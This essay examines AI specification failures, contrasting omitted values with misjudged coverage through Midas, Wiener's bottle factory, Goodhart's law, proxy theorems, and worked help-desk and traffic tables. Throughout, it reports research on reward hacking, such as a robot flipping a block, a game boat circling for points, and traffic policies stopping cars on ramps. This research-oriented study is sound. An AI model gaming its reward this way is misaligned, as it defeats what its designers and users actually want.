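# Omitted Values and Misjudged Coverage: Two Ways AI Specifications Fail

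## Two ways a specification can fail

A specification is the statement of a task that an AI system works from. It can be a reward function that scores the system's behaviour, a set of rules, or a written instruction. A system can satisfy its specification and still produce a bad result. The author may have left out something that mattered, or may have written terms that applied to different cases than the author had predicted. Writers on AI safety often treat these two failures as one, and they often use the same story to do so.

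In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers Midas, king of Phrygia, any gift he chooses, in thanks for looking after an old companion. In the literal translation in Utah State University's *Midas and the Golden Touch*, Midas asks that whatever he touches with his body turn to tawny gold. In the fuller English version in Theoi's *Midas*, he immediately tries the gift on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth, ripe wheat, an apple and some doorposts, and rejoices. Then his servants set out a meal. The bread stiffens in his hand, the meat turns to gold when his teeth touch it, and the wine becomes liquid gold in his mouth.

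Midas does not discover at the table that he values food. He valued it all along, and his servants were laying a meal he expected to eat. What he failed to foresee was how much "whatever I touch" would include. Bacchus, who granted the wish with regret, evidently did foresee it. The wording was also wider than it needed to be: a wish about his hands would have let a servant feed him, whereas *corpore*, "with my body", took in his teeth and mouth. Two of the things he had tested, the wheat and the apple, were food. He was pleased with both and drew no conclusion. (The daughter who turns to gold in some retellings, such as the one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), does not appear in Ovid.)

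In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a different kind of failure. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener does not say what the owner had in mind. On the simplest reading, the owner knew the program would make as many bottles as the plant could, and a full list of its output would not have surprised him, but he never considered who would buy the bottles.

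### The basic terms

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) use "specification" for the work of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want. The word can also mean the product of that work: the reward function, score, rule, contract term or written instruction that states the task. Midas and the factory owner gave faulty specifications in this second sense.

A reward function assigns a number to what a system does, and training adjusts the system to raise the total. The number depends on features, which are properties of a situation that a reward function or rule can take into account. Much of what people want is hard to express in features, so designers instead use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for what they want. Rudner and Toner observe that the usual design of machine learning algorithms forces designers to rely on proxies, and that good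 proxies get harder to find as tasks grow more complex.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot experiment that shows how a proxy can go wrong. The designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the robot was not touching the block. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it. The coverage of the height term, meaning the set of cases to which it in fact applies, included an upturned block as well as a stacked one. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call it reward hacking, and a much-cited example is a boat in a racing game that circles for points instead of finishing. The term "specification gaming" describes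 what the system did but does not identify what the specification's author did wrong.

### Three sets of cases

Take one term of a specification and all the cases that might fall under it. Three sets matter:

- I, the cases the author wants the term to cover;
- E, the cases the wording in fact covers;
- P, the cases the author predicted it would cover.

The usual way to judge a rule is to compare I with E. A term is over-inclusive if E contains cases outside I, and under-inclusive if I contains cases outside E. Wiener calls for this kind of comparison when he warns that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels: what the designer wants, the proxy the designer writes down, and what the system does. None of these levels covers what the designer expected the proxy to do. P records that expectation,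 and without it nobody can tell why I and E differ.

An author misjudges coverage when P differs from E. Midas predicted that his wish would cover twigs and doorposts, but it also covered his dinner. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) formalizes a closely related failure. It uses two models of the same task, the one the user believes and the one that is true of the robot. The user's expectations are limits on how often the robot visits certain states. For example, it must never visit a forbidden state and must visit a goal state at least sometimes. The user accepts a reward function if, in the user's model, every course of action they think the robot might choose meets all the expectations. The reward function is misspecified if at least one course of action that is optimal in the true model violates an expectation.

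Their smallest example has two switches and two end states, one safe and one unsafe. The supervisor wants the safe state but mixes up which switch leads to which state, and so rewards pressing the one that leads to the unsafe state. I and P agree, and E is the opposite of both. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that for some tasks, no reward function both looks right to the supervisor and sends the robot to the right state.

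A wrong prediction does no damage by itself. Krakovna and colleagues recall that Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The objective of winning covered a good move that the experts had not predicted. Harm comes when E includes unpredicted cases that the author does not want, or leaves out cases that the author was counting on.

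An author omits a value when the prediction was right but the author overlooked a property of the cases that should have changed I. The factory owner wanted every bottle the plant could make, predicted he would get them, and did. He overlooked whether the bottles would sell. Once he considers this, I shrinks to the bottles that have buyers, but no term of the program depends on whether a bottle has a buyer. Until somebody raises the point, all three sets agree, so the owner could check his forecast against the factory's output every week and find no error.

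The phrase "should have changed I" leaves room for hindsight. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that unless the relevant intention is fixed independently of the outcome, almost any harm can later be called unintended. Großmann compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an act by what was knowable at the time. Likewise, a property must count as overlooked only if the author already held the value that makes it matter. The factory owner meets this condition, since they presumably wanted to stay solvent before production began.

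One term can fail in both ways at once. Rudner and Toner discuss social media platforms that rank content by engagement, measured by signals such as clicks and time on the site, and that appear to serve disinformation and extremist material because some users find it absorbing. Suppose the designer of such a ranking expected engagement to pick out posts that people enjoy, and never considered that a post might radicalise its reader. The designer was wrong about which posts the ranking would promote, since it also favours extremist posts that grip a minority, and wrong about which posts it should promote. Correcting one error would not expose the other. If shown a true list of the top posts, the designer might find some of them distasteful but still leave them up. If warned about radicalisation, the designer would agree that it was terrible but assume that the ranking did not favour posts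 that cause it.

### What "unknown value" can mean

People sometimes explain these failures by saying that the author's values were unknown, which can mean at least three things. One is that the author had no view on that kind of case until it arose, so there was no value to leave out.

An author may also hold a value but not think of it while writing the specification. Experiments on human decision-making suggest that this is common. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), people listed their objectives for consequential decisions and left out nearly half of those they later identified as relevant. They rated the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed unaided. The paper reports the same pattern in a real strategic decision at a high-tech firm. A follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson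 and Keeney, 2010), concluded that people did not think broadly enough about the range of relevant objectives, and did not think deeply enough to state each one within the range they did consider. The participants were making their own decisions, not writing instructions for a machine, so the figure of nearly half may not apply to specifications. But the studies do show that a person can hold a value, rank it highly, and still fail to mention it.

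A specification can also omit a value that the user knows well. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user would never think to mention water, because they cannot picture making tea without it. In terms of the three sets, this is misjudged coverage, because the user's P holds only tea made with water and a literal reading of the request covers more. The robot does use water, but it takes the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the user may have forgotten to specify the quality, or may have overlooked the possibility that the robot could use bad leaves. The first would be an omitted value and the second a failed prediction, although the request and the tea are the same either way.

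Midas's food is the same kind of case as the water, though several writers classify it differently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, call his wish an incomplete representation of his desires. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, uses Midas to illustrate that when an objective depends on only some of the variables people care about, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws a similar lesson, that a simple measure of value leaves out myriads of unstated constraints. All of them are right about the text, since the wish has no term for food. But the term is missing because Midas did not see that the wish would apply to bread, and so had no reason to write an exception for it.

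### Failures that are neither

Some bad results look like the effect of an omitted value or misjudged coverage but have another cause. An author may knowingly leave a value out and correctly predict the result. The reason can be innocent, such as the engineering effort needed to include the value, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare to the effort of drafting a complete contract. The reason can also be malice or indifference, which Rudner and Toner note can lead to harm even when a system's objective is well specified.

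Other values are left out because they are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the designers of a content recommender who care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. They know what they have left out but have no way to quantify it.

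A coding error is a separate kind of failure, because the specification in the machine is not the one the author meant to write. Mechergui and Sreedharan set such bugs aside in *Expectation Alignment*, and add that misspecified rewards are frequent even without them. Bugs in a simulator, however, are cases of misjudged coverage. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The reward code may have been just what its author intended, but the mistake lay in assumptions about the simulator's physics. Krakovna and colleagues write that such assumptions are often details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

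Lastly, even if the specification is correct, the system may learn something else from it. Großmann uses the established term goal misgeneralization for a model that behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) uses two broader terms, inner alignment problem for a mismatch between a well-specified objective and the behaviour that emerges, and outer alignment problem for a misspecified objective. Omitted values and misjudged coverage are both outer alignment problems.

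### Why the distinction might matter

A repair is a change to a specification, or to the way a system reads or learns it, that should stop a failure from recurring. The two failures seem to need different repairs. Fixing an omitted value requires learning more about what people want, while fixing misjudged coverage requires better predicting which cases a term will cover. The supervisor with the two switches already knows what to want, so an interview about safety would not uncross the switches. The factory owner could have had a perfect forecast of production and still gone bankrupt.

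The distinction may not be so useful in practice. Großmann groups what people want and what an action will cause under one heading, the epistemic problem of specification, and gives an example where neither remedy helps much. An AI system helps a drug company with a protein interaction that appears harmless given current knowledge, and later a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. People's values have not changed, and no one could have been expected to predict the pathogen.

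The tea example raises a different doubt. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the robot gains nothing by asking whether the user is sure they need only tea, because the user will say yes. Asking whether the user would mind tea without water gets a useful answer, but the robot must first have thought of that case, so the question both elicits a value and predicts a case. No one can go through every case this way, either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a foolproof specification could require spelling out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours.

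## What happens when a value is left out

Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this case to explain what it calls negative side effects. A human mover would walk round the vase without being told, but a robot rewarded only for moving the box will probably knock it over. The vase has no effect on the robot's score, so even a tiny saving of time is enough to make the robot take the direct route.

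The designer could subtract points for a broken vase. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because a room in use is already arranged more or less as people like it. The designer correctly predicted that the reward would cover delivered boxes, but overlooked what else a delivery might involve.

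*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests this problem in a small environment based on the puzzle game Sokoban. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal tile. The agent can push the box down, which it can't undo, or take a longer path and push the box right, which it can. The reward depends only on reaching the goal, so the agent has no incentive to take the longer path.

In both cases the damage is limited to things in the way, so a vase in the far corner of the room would survive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study a world in which every omitted value is effectively in the way.

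### Why optimisation pushes omitted values down

Their model has these parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing a person cares about.
- The person's true utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. All the attributes therefore draw on shared resources.
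- Each attribute i has a floor, b_i, below which it cannot go.
- The proxy rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others.
- The robot changes the world step by step, through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the robot could spend on an attribute the proxy does count. The new state would be possible and would score higher, so the earlier state could not have been the final one. The proof holds whether the designer forgot the attribute or left it out knowingly.

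The main theorem concerns when an attribute at its floor becomes a disaster, and it depends on a condition called compactness. Compactness requires that, for any level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u is closed and bounded. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds exactly when, for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute missing from it, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower if that attribute's floor is low enough. Since u can be any number, the loss has no limit if the floors are low enough, whatever optimisation method is used.

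The content recommender illustrates the theorem. Whichever two of its four attributes serve as the proxy, the users and designers eventually end up worse off than at the start.

### An example with three values

In this example, software runs a help desk with 24 staff-hours a day. The owner cares about speed, accuracy and courtesy, and true utility is the sum of the three scores. A score of s takes 2^s hours, so each further point doubles the hours needed. This rule comes from a two-attribute example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth. Scores can be negative. A courtesy score of −5, which might mean that staff insult callers, takes less than two minutes a day.

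The best plan spends eight hours on each attribute and scores 3 on each, for a total of 9. Suppose the owner's proxy is speed plus accuracy. The desk starts with 16 hours on courtesy, and the software moves those hours to speed and accuracy in equal shares.

| Courtesy score | Hours on courtesy | Speed and accuracy, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
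| 3 | 8 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 8.64 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.46 | 6.92 | 7.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.52 | 7.05 | 7.05 |
| −5 | 0.03 | 3.58 | 7.17 | 2.17 |
| −20 | almost 0 | 3.58 | 7.17 | −12.83 |

The software helps at first, because the desk was putting too much into courtesy. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the owner's true utility falls. Lowering courtesy from −5 to −20 adds less than 0.004 to the proxy but reduces true utility by 15 points. The decline stops only when courtesy reaches its minimum. True utility ends at 7.05 if that minimum is 0 and at −12.83 if it is −20.

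### When an omission does no harm

One of Neth's two objections to the theorem is based on the floor. Suppose the help desk starts with a score of 2 on everything, which uses only half the available hours and gives a utility of 6. If the floor for courtesy is 0, the software raises utility to 7.05, so the owner is better off even though callers get ruder service. Compactness holds here, but optimising the proxy does no net harm, so in Neth's view compactness is too weak a condition to explain when proxies fail.

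Neth also argues that compactness is too strong a condition. It rules out any utility function with a lower limit, but proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Squeezing the owner's utility onto a scale from 0 to 1 would keep the plans in the same order, but compactness would no longer hold.

Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some missing attribute starts above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. When both conditions hold, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A help desk that starts with three scores of 3 meets the requirement, since no plan with courtesy at 0 gives more than 7.05, but the desk that starts with three scores of 2 does not. This seems a better test in practice because it concerns the present situation and does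 not require anyone to imagine unlimited losses.

An omission is also harmless if the best plan would neglect the omitted attribute anyway. In one of Neth's examples, x and y cost the same, but y is worth twice as much. The best plan puts everything into y, so a proxy that counts only y gives the right answer.

Other omissions fall outside the model, which assumes that every attribute uses shared resources. A robot needs none of those resources to keep a vase whole in the far corner. Some damage is also minor. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) sorts side effects by severity, from mild ones that people can largely ignore to safety-critical ones. It notes that some may be unavoidable, such as when a robot has to push a box over a rug and dirties the rug.

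The model best fits tasks where one limited resource has to serve every value. A content feed divides its users' attention, and a university department that maximises its publication count, another of Neth's examples, divides its researchers' time. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents, which have finite computation for each task. Their model follows work by economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who proved that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones that are easy to measure.

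In Wang and Huang's model, an agent still gives an unevaluated quality a weight of (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's true importance and λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives behaviour. An evaluated quality gets a weight of (1 − λ)w + λr, where r is its weight in the reward. Wang and Huang prove that, for any λ between 0 and 1, the agent never puts more effort into unevaluated qualities than the ideal plan would, and in general puts in less. This result is milder than the 2020 one. If λ is one half and the reward weights match the true ones, the help desk still spends 4.8 hours on courtesy, and total utility is 8.79 out of a possible 9.

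The second, less reassuring result concerns agents with several tools, which can use each tool badly and can also combine any two of them badly. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools create at least 210, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of what matters. This assumes that each interacting pair needs its own check. Coverage should shrink less where a single test of the final product catches most mistakes.

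### Omitted payoffs in bail decisions

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) looked for this kind of failure in records of real decisions. Judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail defendants or release them before trial, and each decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. An algorithm may predict crime better than a judge does, but the judge may also care about things outside the prediction, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. These omitted payoffs can make an algorithm look better than a judge because the comparison ignores part of what the judge was trying to achieve.

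Another problem was that the records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, so a lenient judge's records show how some defendants behave that a stricter judge would have jailed.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" simulated using an algorithm to decide which defendants to jail before trial. The algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The paper also separately examined other outcomes that judges might care about. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the same gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. On these measures, the algorithm did not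 lower total crime by sacrificing something else the judges wanted.

One plausible explanation is that the judges, like the help desk that used half its hours, left so much room for improvement that an algorithm could do better on several counts at once. However, the test can only cover payoffs that somebody has thought of and that appear in the data.

Later work also shows that the result depends on the comparison. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* compares Black and white defendants in New York City with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. A sophisticated algorithm recommended releasing the white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher, although its training data did not include race or ethnicity. This finding is compatible with that of Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared an algorithm with judges, because an algorithm can produce smaller disparities than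 judges do and still treat equally risky people differently.

### Including a value with the wrong weight

Adding the missing value to the proxy does not guarantee a good result. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, a restaurant trains an agent to care about both meals served and customer satisfaction, and gives it accurate data on each. Some proxies that reward both still lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

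Cross and colleagues' theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the possible states are bounded, a proxy of this kind can reduce human value to a given level if and only if some point on the frontier is that bad. They prove that such proxies exist but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. They add that reaching the lowest possible value requires a set of possible states with an unusual shape.

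In the help desk example, if the proxy gives courtesy a tenth of the weight of the other two scores, the software stops at a courtesy score of 0.19, and true utility is 7.22. With a hundredth of the weight, courtesy falls to −3.07 and utility to 4.09. Both utilities are well below 9, but far above the −12.83 that results from leaving courtesy out with a floor of −20. Including the value at all matters more than getting its weight right when the floor is low, but when the floor is 0, including it at a tenth of its proper weight gains almost nothing.

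A proxy can also fail severely when it includes the real goal but rewards something else as well. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate step that is useful only for reaching the goal. The goal brings a much larger reward, but pursuing it commits the agent to a long time in a state with little reward. The agent therefore gets more reward on average by staying at the intermediate step forever.

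### How far the optimisation goes

The 2020 theorem describes the end result of optimisation, but not how soon the harm begins. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) link the danger to the system's capability. They observe that most recorded examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

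Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as well as its human managers can run it. If it makes random changes, it is unlikely to get one accepted, so it would need skill to do serious damage. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results. In the help desk example, this would mean stopping the software at the second row of the table. One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, revising the proxy at regular intervals, also depends on people stepping in before optimisation goes too far.

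*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall in the training of language models. Early in training, answers that earn a higher reward also tend to be better. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The cause differs from the help desk's. The owner's proxy measured speed and accuracy correctly throughout and only lacked a term for courtesy, whereas the evaluator gives high scores to answers without the quality it was built to detect.

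## What happens when a term covers the wrong cases

When an author misjudges coverage, the specification does have a term for what the author wants, and the term usually works in the cases the author had in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers who write a reward by hand usually imagine a distribution of behaviour and pick a reward that captures the goal under it. For example, a designer might reward average vehicle speed to make simulated traffic flow well. When people drive as they normally do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But software that controls a few of the cars can also raise the average by stopping those cars on the on-ramp, so that nobody on the highway has to slow down to let them in. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the designer would have little reason to consider this case.

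Laidlaw and colleagues use this idea to define reward hacking. They start with a base policy, a reference way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The correlation gives no information about behaviour outside the base policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. That reward can be arbitrarily low in situations the base policy never reaches, because no observation rules this out. A designer could check average speed against years of traffic records, find it reliable throughout, and still be wrong about what an optimiser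 would do with it.

### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure equals the goal plus random error, because choosing whatever scores highest also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate who scores 10 points above average on the measure will be, on average, only 5 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this gap unavoidable with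 any inexact measure. An author misjudges coverage only by expecting the full 10 points, and one who knows how noisy the measure is can allow for the gap.

Some kinds of error are much worse than others. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a few very large errors can dominate the highest scores, and among those scores the measure and the goal are negatively correlated.

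In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A designer may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that looks straight only in the observed range. Or the relationship may change at a boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* likens the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation. It considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

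Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades raises a measure of learning without helping them learn more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, a model that learns to score another model's answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

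The adversarial form involves other agents with their own goals. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The authorities expected "dead cobra" to cover snakes caught in the wild, but it also covered farmed ones.

Several forms often occur together. Stopping cars on a ramp is extremal because it lies far outside normal driving, and causal because it raises speed without improving commutes.

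### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied faulty rewards in four simulated environments. In each one they trained policies, which are neural networks that choose actions:

- **Traffic.** The policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one.
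- **COVID response.** Each day the policy tightens, loosens or keeps the current level of social distancing rules, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Riverraid.** The policy flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies in an Atari game.
- **Blood glucose.** Every five minutes the policy decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes.

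Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments, trained policies on them, and scored the policies on the true rewards. They sort the faults into three classes. In misweighting, the proxy counts the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological misspecification, it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a scope misspecification, it measures something over too small an area or period. Their example of wrong scope is a city that monitors speeds only on highways, because covering every road is too costly, and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

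### The highway example in numbers

Suppose 6,000 cars an hour cross a city, and each travels 10 km, either on the highway or on local streets. Cars on the highway travel at 110 km/h, minus 15 km/h for every thousand cars an hour that use it. Cars on local streets travel at 50 km/h, minus 10 km/h for every thousand. The city installs software to control the signals on the highway's ramps and rewards it for highway speed.

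| Cars on highway | Cars on local streets | Highway speed (km/h) | Local speed (km/h) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 20 | – | 30.0 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 35 | 40 | 16.8 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 30 | 14.7 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 65 | 20 | 19.6 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 80 | 10 | 42.5 |

If the city's records contain only the first three situations, they show trips getting shorter as the highway gets faster, and officials will reasonably expect this to continue. The reward keeps rising in the last two rows, but the average trip almost triples. If the software cuts highway traffic to 1,000 cars, the highway runs at 95 km/h and the local streets come to a standstill.

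The officials know where their sensors are, but they wrongly expected only signal plans that shorten trips to score well. The reward also gives high scores to plans that keep cars off the highway.

The fault here is in which cars the term covers, not in its use of speed. The average speed of all 6,000 cars would have peaked at 43 km/h in the third row, where trips are shortest. But averaging over every car can fail too. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 50 km/h because 19 of them are making room for one that is merging. If that car stops on the ramp and the others speed up to 60 km/h, the average rises to 57 km/h even though one car never arrives. Pan and colleagues' policies made this kind of trade at the on-ramp.

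### Which classes count as misjudged coverage

Pan and colleagues planted all nine faults, so none was a real designer's mistake. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that a designer wrote each proxy in good faith. The fourth column shows what happened to the true reward as the policies got larger.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Class | True reward | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
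| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No drop | Neither |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Sudden drop | Neither |
| Traffic | Uses average speed for commute time | Ontology | Sudden drop | Misjudged coverage |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Sudden drop | Misjudged coverage |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No drop | Neither |
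| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Sudden drop | Omitted value |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No drop | Neither |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontology | No drop | Misjudged coverage |
| Glucose | Uses health risk for treatment cost | Ontology | Drop, not sudden | Either |

Misweighting is a different failure from omitting a value or misjudging a term's coverage. A reward can have a term for lane changes that covers exactly the ones the designer expected, yet penalise them too little relative to its other terms.

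Wrong scope is misjudged coverage if the author expects the measured part to represent the whole. If a city foresaw that traffic would divert onto local streets and accepted this to save money on sensors, it made a deliberate trade-off instead.

The ontological class includes both kinds of failure. Average speed is a clear case of misjudged coverage, but the COVID proxy omits a value, because it counts infections and the severity of restrictions but not political cost. Larger policy networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. A designer who predicted that schedule exactly could still have approved of it until somebody pointed out that strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest.

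In the glucose environment, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger policies lowered the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger policy's treatment still cost more overall. A designer who never thought about money omitted a value, while one who assumed fewer emergencies would lower the bills misjudged coverage. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same environment with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin. Whether the mistake is prioritising health or prioritising savings depends on what the designer wanted, which can't be determined from the simulator.

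In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, while the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. The shooting penalty was mostly harmless, because larger policies flew better and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some policies, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, and the survival reward covered this case too.

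### How capability affected the results

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their policies by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxies, larger policies earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. At the on-ramp, for example, small policies merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped instead of merging. A designer who tested only small policies would have seen the proxy working as intended.

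Of the four sudden drops, two are cases of misjudged coverage, one of an omitted value and one of misweighting, so a sudden drop is not enough to identify which kind of mistake the author made.

A policy can become more capable without becoming larger. In Riverraid, larger policies did no worse when the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Giving the traffic policy finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. More COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, had a similar but slight effect.

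Pan and colleagues measured how well each faulty proxy correlated with the true reward, once very early in training and once when the policy reached its highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower the second time but usually still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. Only average speed at the on-ramp had a negative correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared proxy-trained policies with a base policy in three of these environments. In the traffic simulation, where the true reward is negative total commute time, the base policy scored about −2,280. A policy trained on average speed scored −57,380, roughly 25 times worse, and one trained on the true reward scored −930. In the glucose simulation, the base policy scored −72,600 and the proxy-trained policy −599,000. They also tested a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Optimising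 the proxy cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

### A health-care score that used cost for need

The faults in these simulations were deliberate, but a widely used health-care algorithm had a real one. US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but the developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs.

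It worked well by that measure. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to problems in patients' dealings with the health system, including lower trust and doctors' biases. They simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin, which raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

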